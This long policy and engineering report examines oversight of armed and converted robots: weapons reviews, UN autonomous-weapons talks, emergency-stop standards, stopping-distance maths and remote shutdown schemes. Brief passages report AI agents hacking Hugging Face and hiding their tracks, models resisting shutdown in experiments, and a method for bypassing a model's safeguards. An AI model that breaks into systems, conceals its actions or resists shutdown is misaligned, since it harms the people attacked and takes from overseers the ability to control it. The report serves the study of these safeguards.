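A modified version of an approved weapon can normally rely on the earlier approval. It needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the changes fundamentally affect human judgement over the use of force. Replacing a worn leg would not require a new review, but moving an unmodified robot from an empty minefield to an occupied town might. This makes it one of the few military rules that can apply when only the robot's task changes.

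### Whether the directive has changed

The 2023 text of the directive appears to still be in force in early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, which implies that they had not been replaced. No amendment or replacement has become public since. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the committees don't have to tell the public.

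The organisation around the directive has changed a great deal. In June, President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth then put uncrewed systems under a single manager who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A powerful new command could press for quicker reviews or more waivers even if the directive stays the same.

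### Legal reviews under Article 36

Most other armies have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and their main check is a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires this review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

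Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its expected use, so a review of the robot would have to state where it will operate and against whom. A finding that it is lawful in a trench with no civilians nearby may not hold in a market town.

"New" means new to the state acquiring the weapon. If the German army bought the American unit's armed robot, Germany would have to review it even if American lawyers had already done so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also advises states to review a weapon again after a modification that changes its function. The rifle mount is arguably such a modification, and the targeting software plainly is, because it makes a choice that earlier reviewers assumed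 a soldier would make.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, but it provides for no inspectors, sets no procedure and does not require states to publish the results. Surveys have found regular review systems in only about 20 of the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. Others may review weapons quietly or case by case, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

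### When the software keeps changing

Lawyers can review a rifle once and rely on the result for decades, but targeting software may change every few weeks. An update that improves the software's average performance can still make it perform worse in important situations.

Suppose testers show the robot 1,000 pictures of unarmed people, 100 of whom are carrying tools such as shovels. The original software wrongly labels ten people as armed, including one with a tool. The updated version mislabels eight, including six with tools. The overall error rate has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but the rate for people with tools has risen from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. A lawyer who saw only the overall figures would approve an update that made the robot more dangerous to people carrying tools, such as farmers.

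Thorough testing takes time. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot makes fewer than one such mistake in 1,000 decisions, testers need enough trials in a row without a mistake, n, to satisfy

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives about 3,000. A single mistake means they need more, and the trials have to resemble the place where the robot will fight. A team that updates its software every Friday cannot do this by hand each week. Automated tests on recorded video would help, but an enemy who changes uniforms or camouflage can make last month's video misleading.

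Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after changes to a weapon's operating state, including changes that come from machine learning. Article 36 has no specific rule on updates. Reviewers could approve a range of behaviour instead of a single version, such as a list of permitted targets, places and error rates, and review the system again when an update falls outside that range. This works only if someone measures how each update behaves and can withhold it.

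### The UN talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 they worked on the issue through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report containing elements of a possible agreement.

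The report describes these weapons as combinations of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair explained just before the report was adopted that the description does not depend on a system's original purpose or main function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to make purpose or function the test. This is the most important choice in the text for converted robots, because an armed version could still fall under the description even if the manufacturer intended the robot for civilian use.

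An earlier draft covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final text uses a looser phrase, "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that, read literally, the new wording could make a sensor part of a weapon merely because it can feed information to one, and so bring the sensor under Article 36. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If the article is right, the unit's robot might need a legal review even before anyone mounts a rifle on it, because its camera could find targets for an armed drone.

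The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) went further on modifications than Article 36 does. It called for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It would also have had states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning in the field.

According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph from the text in the last week because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk of someone diverting these weapons after a transfer.

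In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the review conference in November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to negotiating one.

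The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and had said in September that each state should decide for itself how people control these weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Britain and China welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept, a position that committed neither to a treaty. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, had stated for the record that the text created no new duties for it, including on legal reviews.

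The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now draft an instrument and not just its elements, but a single state can still stop it becoming law. Until at least 2029, the American unit will be subject to its own department's rules, and most other armies to whatever reviews their governments choose to hold.

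### Conversion at the front

In Ukraine, soldiers and volunteers have converted more commercial drones than any peacetime procedure could have handled. They fitted camera drones with 3D-printed clips that release grenades, and strapped anti-tank warheads to small racing-style drones that pilots fly into vehicles. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, including robots with machine guns.

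A maker that wants to sell drones in bulk to the Ukrainian state generally needs the defence ministry to admit the model for military use, a process the government simplified in 2023. Drones that charities donate or that units build in their own workshops can reach the front without this approval. When a workshop tries out a new release clip, for example, the pilots report whether it works and a local commander decides whether to use it. Ukraine has joined Additional Protocol I and has no wartime exemption from Article 36, but it has published little about how, or whether, lawyers examine such changes to drones.

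Most of these machines leave the choice of target to a pilot, which makes the lack of a formal review easier to defend. Jamming is weakening that safeguard. When it cuts the radio link, a drone with lock-on software can finish its approach to a target the pilot has already picked. In 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Under the American definitions, a drone with this software is semi-autonomous. A program that searched for a new target after losing the first would make it autonomous, and a soldier at the front could install that program as easily as the lock-on software.

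### Speed against central review

The military case for local decisions is strong. An enemy can learn to jam a radio frequency within weeks, and a unit that waits a year for permission to change frequency will lose drones, and perhaps the soldiers who depended on them. People at the front also know which fixes work. American officials have similar complaints about their own system. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the new command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), published in November, describes another Hegseth memo, which is meant to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

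The case for central review is strongest when software chooses human targets. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which this would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The robot would have to recognise that a man has a gun and also whether he is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may be lawful targets only temporarily, such as a bus that carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

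A local workshop would struggle to find such failures because it has few test cases, cannot test how the weapon responds to civilians, and works for a commander who needs the weapon that week. A software mistake can also affect far more robots than a bad weld, because a unit can send a faulty program to every robot in the army overnight. The ICRC adds that armed groups could modify these weapons and that police might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

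Much of this conflict disappears if the level of approval depends on what a change affects. Units could change radios, batteries, tyres and brackets themselves and report the changes afterwards. Any change that affects who chooses the target, what counts as a target or where the robot may fire would go to lawyers and testers outside the unit. They could work near the front and answer in days. Directive 3000.09 already makes a similar distinction, and lawyers stay involved even under its emergency waiver.

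Soldiers would still have to recognise which kind of change they were making. An update that tells the robot what to do when jamming cuts its link looks like a radio repair, and a unit under fire would want it immediately. But if the update tells the robot to carry on and find its own targets, the unit has built an autonomous weapon, and people outside the unit might not know.

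## Emergency stops on the machine

The people who approved a robot may be miles away when it is moving, so somebody closer needs a way to stop it. The simplest is an emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, says people should recognise the button without thinking.

### What the button has to do

Two international standards set most of the rules. ISO 13850, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers what an emergency stop has to achieve. IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines. Under ISO 13850:

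- A single human action must trigger the stop.
- The stop must work at all times and override every other function, without impairing protective ones such as the release of trapped people.
- The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine.
- The stop should normally cover the whole machine.
- Stopping must not create new hazards, and nobody should have to weigh up the consequences before pressing.

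Stopping a drone above a crowd without creating a new hazard is much harder than stopping a conveyor belt. The standard exempts hand-held machines and any machine that an emergency stop would not make safer. It also treats the emergency stop as a backup, so a maker cannot leave out guards or other safety functions and rely on somebody pressing the button in time.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power that drives the motors.

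| Category | What happens to the power | Allowed as an emergency stop? | Likely effect on a legged robot | Likely effect on a flying drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Yes | Collapses | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Yes | Sits down, then goes limp | Lands, then its rotors stop |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | No | Stands still | Hovers |

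An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, according to the standard as quoted by JVL, a motor maker. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses but is a poor emergency stop because a fault or a stray command could set the motors moving again.

Cutting the power immediately isn't always the safest way to stop a robot, even one bolted to the floor. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that in a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, each joint of the company's robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, which is controlled, the arm stays on the path. The emergency button on an arm from Techman Robot triggers a category 1 stop, but if the robot detects a fault in the stop function, it usually cuts the power at once, because a controlled stop depends on the controls working.

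Techman also warns that an emergency stop cuts power to the gripper, which may drop what it is holding. A robot converted into a weapon could be holding a gas canister or an explosive charge, which the stop's designers probably did not plan for.

### From the button to the motor

In a typical design, pressing the button opens two sets of electrical contacts, so the stop still works if one set sticks. A safety relay, or a small controller used only for safety, detects the break and signals the motor drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. For a category 0 stop, the drives use safe torque off, which prevents the motors from producing turning force. For category 1, they use safe stop 1, which slows the motors before doing the same, as SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* sets out. A cut wire has the same effect as a pressed button, so damage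 to the circuit normally stops the machine.

The emergency stop should not depend on the robot's main computer. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, lists software errors and radio interference among the causes of robot control faults, and notes that the safety-related parts of a control system have to meet stricter design and testing requirements. A computer that plans routes and processes video runs far too much code to test that thoroughly. Someone may also be pressing the button because that computer has frozen.

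An AI model would be an even worse link, because it can take seconds to respond, it may misread the situation, and nobody can test it on every input it might receive. If the model is sending the robot towards a person, a stop that goes through it depends on the part that has failed.

An emergency stop on a separate circuit should also keep working when an owner installs new software, provided the software cannot change the safety controller's settings. But the stop button cannot disable a clamped-on rifle that has its own trigger. A company that arms robots for an army could run the weapon's firing circuit through the emergency stop, but a hobbyist has no reason to.

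### How far the robot travels first

A moving robot covers some ground before it starts to brake and some more while braking. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the total delay before braking starts and a is the rate of braking. Take a robot moving at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, which brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The total delay is 1.25 seconds, made up of 0.75 seconds for a person to notice the danger and press the button, 0.25 for the radio link and 0.25 for the robot's own electronics. The robot travels 2 metres during the delay and 0.64 while braking, or 2.64 metres in all.

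Three quarters of that distance comes from the delay, so a slow radio link matters more than weak brakes. If the link takes half a second longer, the robot travels 3.44 metres. If the link takes two seconds longer, perhaps because the controller has to keep resending the signal through thick walls, the robot travels 5.84 metres, enough to cross a large room.

With the same braking force, a payload that made the robot 25 per cent heavier would add only 16 centimetres to its original stopping distance of 2.64 metres. Doubling its speed to 3.2 metres per second would increase that distance to 6.56 metres. OSHA advises employers to recheck how well their robots stop after installation, and a police force would be wise to do the same after adding equipment or software to a robot.

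A button on the robot's body avoids the radio delay. But a person has to reach it while the robot is moving, and they would be reluctant to do so if the robot were behaving strangely.

### Machines that need power to stay up

A wheeled robot on level ground can lose power and stay where it is. A legged robot needs its motors and software to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it collapse. A 34-kilogram Spot that collapsed on a staircase could tumble onto anyone below. A drone that lost power 30 metres up would hit the ground at about 24 metres per second (87 kilometres per hour), ignoring air resistance.

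Category 1 looks like the better choice for both, since a legged robot can sit down and a drone can land before the power goes off. But a controlled stop needs working balance or flight software, which may be what has failed. One solution is a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the robot has finished sitting down. A robot whose software had failed completely could still walk 3.2 metres in that time, so the designer has to weigh how far the robot could travel against how hard it would fall.

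Existing standards give designers little help with this choice. According to a proposal for a new standard from BSI, the British standards body, the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, doesn't address the risks of robots moving around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial use. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* adds that neither the rules for fixed robots nor those for trucks fit the dangers of falling and regaining balance. For now, companies that use humanoid robots bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026).

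The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft, so its requirements could change. Work on it began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the drafting group. ISO's *Robotics*, the public summary of the draft, says these robots "could become unstable in the absence of power", but does not specify which stop category they should use.

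The draft would also miss most of the robots that police and soldiers use. It covers only industrial workplaces that restrict public access, and it excludes flying robots and any robot whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. It would cover a Spot patrolling a chemical plant by itself, but not one that an officer was steering through a house in Hyannis.

### When the radio link fails

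A stop button on a hand-held controller does nothing if its signal cannot reach the robot, so the robot has to stop by itself. One common method is a heartbeat, a short message that the controller sends several times a second. If too many messages in a row fail to arrive, the robot stops.

It is difficult to decide how many missed messages should make the robot brake. Suppose the controller sends ten messages a second and the robot brakes after missing five in a row. At 1.6 metres per second, it travels 0.8 metres before braking and 1.44 metres in total, ignoring any delay in its electronics. If interference randomly destroys one message in ten, the robot will miss five in a row about once every three hours. Braking after three missed messages would shorten the stopping distance by 32 centimetres but stop the robot about every two minutes. Real interference tends to come in bursts, so engineers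 would have to test the setting in the kind of building where the robot will work.

The right response also depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can usually brake, and a legged one can sit down. A drone can hover until its battery runs low, land where it is, or fly back to where it took off, but any of these could be wrong over a motorway or a fire. A weapon should lose the ability to fire when the link drops, but a robot carrying an explosive charge can still endanger people nearby if it stops halfway down a hallway.

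If a robot stops whenever its link fails, anyone with a radio jammer can also halt it. Police might accept that risk for an inspection robot, but armies often do not. Some drones in Ukraine keep going without a link, but their pilots then can't call off the attack.

### Rules for stopping AI

The EU's AI Act includes a stop requirement of its own, which will apply to high-risk systems such as police face matching from December 2027. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

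- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- stay alert to the tendency to trust its results too much;
- interpret those results correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The article also requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border guards if they consider it disproportionate. An officer might then send a robot after someone when only one colleague has confirmed the match.

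Article 14 is about stopping an AI system, which is not always the same as stopping a robot. If a police robot uses a separate program to match faces, a button that stops the matching might satisfy the article even if the robot keeps walking. An ordinary emergency stop would halt the robot's legs but might leave the camera and the matching program running. Such a robot needs both buttons, and its operators need to know what each one does.

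Microsoft has instead drafted rules for the AI model itself. In September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the company's own models. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft would require models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. A model would also have to count any breach of the code as a failure, even if it completed its task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would take public comments for six weeks and then use the code to train its models. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the code is meant to guide their development from 2027.

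Suleyman cited a recent example of why this matters, which he called "a warning shot". In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks.

Microsoft's rule would be useful for AI agents that have no motors to switch off. But training makes a behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it, and some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. A robot maker should therefore keep the separate circuit and treat training a model to stop as an extra precaution. On a legged robot, even a model that always stopped on command would not be enough, because other software would still have to keep the robot upright or lower it to the ground if the model shut down in mid-stride.

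### When the operator is the danger

All these stops work best when something has gone wrong and the operator wants to correct it. But in most conversions, the robot is doing what its operator wants. In Dallas, the officer steering the robot wanted it to reach Johnson, so an emergency stop on his controls would have made no difference unless he had changed his mind. An owner determined to misuse a robot can also disconnect its stop button.

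A police force could give a second stop button to someone outside the tactical team, such as a senior officer who had no part in the plan. ISO 13850 allows several buttons to cover the same machine, and pressing any one of them stops it. This would reverse the arrangement in Dallas, where either of two officers could set off the charge. For the buttons to stop a weapon on the robot as well, the weapon would have to be connected to the stop circuit.

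The second person, who holds the stop button, would need to see the robot's video and understand the plan, or they might halt a rescue at a critical moment. Rank could also make them reluctant to press it, since the police chief approved the Dallas plan and few officers would be comfortable overruling their chief. A force that wanted a real check would have to promise in writing not to punish anyone for pressing the button in good faith, and might prefer to give the job to someone from outside the department.

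### Should bystanders have a button?

In a factory, a worker who sees a colleague in danger can hit the nearest emergency stop without asking permission. Police robots work among untrained people who have not agreed to be near them. Article 14 gives the stop function only to the people assigned to oversee the system, so passers-by have no right under it to an emergency stop they can use.

There is still a good case for putting a stop button on the robot's body where anyone can press it. A bystander may notice a child whom the operator's camera misses behind the robot, and can press the button with no radio delay. If police used the robot to block someone's path unlawfully, the button might also be the only control available to anyone but the police.

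The obvious objection to an emergency stop button on the robot is that a suspect could press it. If Spot had had one on its back in Hyannis, the hostage-taker might have been able to disable the robot. Because ISO 13850 requires someone to reset an emergency stop by hand, an officer would then have had to walk into a room with an armed man, which police were using the robot to avoid. Burglars could similarly switch off a security robot before breaking in, and teenagers could do it for fun.

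This objection is strong in a siege but much weaker on an ordinary patrol. A suspect close enough to press the button may already be able to push the robot over or cover its camera, though the button would be quicker and more reliable. On patrol, a needless stop usually only delays the robot until someone walks over and restarts it.

A less drastic kind of stop could meet much of the objection. The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1, has separate requirements for emergency stops and protective stops, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*. A public button could trigger a protective stop that halted the robot's movement but left its camera, microphone and radio on. The operator would look around, speak to whoever had pressed the button and restart the robot remotely if there was no danger. This would get help to a trapped child while giving a suspect only a few seconds. With a named commander's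 approval, police could switch off the public button for a siege but keep the true emergency stop, which must work at all times.

An emergency stop button on a drone would not help the people under it, because they could not reach it. A button could also fail someone whom a robot has pinned against a wall, because a robot that freezes keeps the person pinned and one that goes limp may rest its whole weight on them. The person needs the robot to back away. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to include reversing but sets no rules for how. Police who plan to block or hold people with a robot should first test on a volunteer how it backs away, because an operator whose camera is pressed against someone's coat may not be able to tell that the person is struggling to breathe.

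## Remote shutdown and who holds it

An emergency stop works only if someone beside the robot or at its controls wants it to stop. Remote shutdown can let someone miles away, such as a regulator, a judge or the robot's maker, stop it against the operator's wishes. Whoever holds this power either orders the machine to switch off or refuses to renew its permission to run. The choice of method matters most when the machine is offline, because it can't receive a shutdown order but can still stop when its permission expires.

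### An "off" command

A machine should not obey an off command from just anyone, so the holder signs each one, much as a maker signs software:

1. The holder writes a message that names the machine, gives the order and includes a number that no earlier message has used.
2. The holder signs the message with a secret key and sends it, usually over the mobile network.
3. The machine checks the signature, the name and the number. The number stops anyone from recording an old order and sending it again.
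4. The machine stops safely, refuses to restart and returns a signed confirmation.

With a good connection, remote shutdown takes seconds. If the robot is in a deep basement, or its owner has disconnected the antenna, the command never arrives and the robot keeps running. The holder receives no confirmation, but that could also happen if the robot stopped and its reply got lost.

### A permission that expires

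*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes another method for AI chips, the processors that train and run large models. An off signal cannot reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and taken offline, so the proposed chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a fixed amount to the chip's allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and when none is left, the circuit blocks functions the chip needs to work.

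A robot could use the same scheme with hours in place of operations, provided it had a clock that its owner could not turn back. If it went offline, it would keep working until its permission ran out and then stop, without anyone having to reach it. A lawful owner with no connection could still renew the permission by plugging in a memory stick, much as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chip licences could arrive on physical media.

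Most of this technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes suspending a customer's cloud account as "widely used" and off-switches built into hardware as largely theoretical. Petrie's chip could have 10,000 of the small circuits in about 0.5 per cent of its area, and a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. If a robot had one computer checking one licence, its owner could get around the check far more easily by replacing the computer.

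### How long a permission should last

If each permission lasts for a time L and the holder renews it at intervals of r, the machine always has between L − r and L left in normal use. Once the holder stops renewing, the machine can run for at most L more. But a lawful user also loses the use of the machine in any outage that lasts longer than the remaining permission.

| | One-hour permission, renewed every 10 minutes | Seven-day permission, renewed daily |
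|---|---|---|
| Longest a revoked machine can run | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Outage a lawful user can always ride out | 50 minutes | 6 days |
| Time lost in a three-hour outage | 2 hours or slightly more | None |
| Time lost in a ten-day outage | Almost all of it | 3 to 4 days |

The one-hour permission would disable a fire service's robots during a long blackout, when the service might need them most. An hour could also be too long to prevent harm, since officers in Dallas devised their plan in 15 to 20 minutes. The seven-day permission would disrupt lawful users less but would let a stolen or misused robot work for a week.

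A robot can use both methods. An off command would stop an online robot within seconds, so an expiring permission would only be needed for robots that nobody could reach, and it could last for days. Petrie recommends licences of about that length for chips, to allow time to restore contact by satellite or deliver licences on storage devices.

The limit of L also holds only if owners cannot save up licences. An owner with four unused seven-day licences, plus the one in use, could run a robot for up to 35 days after the holder stopped issuing them. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. In both of Petrie's designs, the chip also loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. A robot built that way could need a new licence after every battery change,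 so even a short outage might leave it stranded. To avoid this, it would need memory that keeps the allowance without power and that the owner cannot alter.

Permission can also run out at a dangerous moment. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a care robot lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping it halfway could cause the injury the rules are meant to prevent. The proposal therefore treats withdrawing the robot's authority and physically stopping it as separate decisions. The robot could continue within tight limits while a qualified person took over, and its authorisation would state in advance how quickly that person must respond and what happens if nobody is available. An expiring permission makes this easier than a sudden off command, because the software can warn the operator an hour ahead and refuse to start a task it cannot finish before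 the permission expires.

### Who should hold the switch?

The people who detect misuse often cannot stop it. When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later.

Perez, a law professor, also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, they mostly lacked the technical means in cases of physical harm, and the legal authority in cases of informational, economic and social harm. These are models' judgements about what might have happened, so the proportions are only a rough guide. They suggest that robots need better off switches, and that for many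 other AI systems the harder problem is deciding who may use them.

| Holder | Knowledge of misuse | Speed | Independence from the operator | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Little, unless the machine reports back or a journalist calls | Minutes to act, but perhaps weeks to decide | High, though the customer is paying it | Keep customers and avoid scandal |
| Owner | Good | Minutes | None if the owner ordered the misuse | Strong against thieves, weak against its own staff |
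| Police command | Very good during an operation | Seconds | Low | Make the operation succeed |
| Regulator | Mostly from complaints and reports | Hours to weeks | Fairly high | Avoid blame, either for missing misuse or for stopping lawful work |
| Court | Only what the parties present | Hours to months | Highest | No stake, but acts only when someone asks |

These are general tendencies, and a regulator with an officer on call at night could act much faster. But the people who know most about what a robot is doing tend to be less independent of the decision to use it. A police commander watching the robot's video has probably approved what it is doing, while a judge who could take a fresh look may not hear about it until the next day.

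Petrie thinks chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve bad customers to avoid the publicity of refusing them. They could still distribute licences that somebody else had approved. A robot maker could do the same through its existing servers, without having a veto.

Whoever holds the switch also needs a clear duty to use it. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. An agency with a remote switch could fail in the same way if nobody is assigned to watch for misuse.

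### Stolen harvesters

A shutdown switch held by the owner works best against theft. In spring 2022, after Russian forces captured the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, soldiers took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. The soldiers moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found they could not use them because someone had locked them remotely (Fylyppov and Lister, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, CNN).

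The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer with the shutdown, while LADbible (2022), a less reliable outlet, credits John Deere. Either would have needed little evidence to act, because the dealer knew the machines were missing and GPS tracked them to a Chechen village. The soldiers found the machines locked at the end of the journey, so the shutdown could have happened at any time after the theft.

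The shutdown was probably incomplete. *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) reports that the shutdown disabled only some of the machines, and LADbible repeats a claim that soldiers were trying to crack the locks. Thieves can also strip a locked harvester for parts. DW made clear that the story rests largely on one unnamed source in Melitopol. Even if every detail is right, the story offers little evidence about misuse by an owner, who would not want to lock the machine.

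### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's case is closer to the misuse that supplier restrictions try to prevent. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the agency's cloud storage and AI services.

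Microsoft examined its own financial records, emails and other documents, but not the stored calls, because it promises customers not to open their data in this type of investigation. It found evidence about the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands that supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A cloud company can switch off a customer in minutes, but Microsoft made this decision 50 days after the Guardian's article. The New Arab notes that the Associated Press had investigated the military's use of Microsoft products as early as February.

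The delay gave the unit time to prepare. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. The shutdown ended Microsoft's part in the programme, but the unit may have been able to continue it elsewhere, and Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. Suspending the unit's services during the review would have made the data harder to move, but it would also have cut off a customer on the basis of a newspaper article.

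### A government order to Anthropic

A government can also order a supplier to use its switch. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It trained a filter to block the method and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

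The order came three days after Fable's public release, much faster than Microsoft's review. But it had a far wider effect than the government had asked for and came with less explanation. Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic could comply only because it controlled access to the models. It had no such control over the Claude models the military had already deployed, although the government feared a hidden way in.

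### Requiring two holders out of three

The weaknesses of each holder are an argument for sharing control. Suppose that a police robot obeys an off command only if two of three holders sign it: the police department, a civilian oversight board and an on-call judge. Let p be the probability that an attacker controls a given holder's key. A wrongful shutdown requires control of at least two keys, so its probability is

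3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 5 per cent, this comes to about 0.7 per cent. The same formula gives the chance that a justified shutdown succeeds if p is instead the probability that a holder is available and willing to sign. If that probability is 90 per cent, the chance of success is about 97 per cent.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
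| One, from a single holder | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring two out of three holders to agree is better than relying on a single holder on both measures. But the calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, which they often will not. They might keep their keys with the same cloud company, lose power in the same blackout or answer to the same mayor. A convincing fake video could fool all three. If there is a 2 per cent chance that one event compromises every holder, and each holder's total risk is still 5 per cent, the chance of a wrongful shutdown rises to about 2.3 per cent, more than three times the original figure. Choosing holders with different bosses, computers and sources of information matters more than adding a fourth holder.

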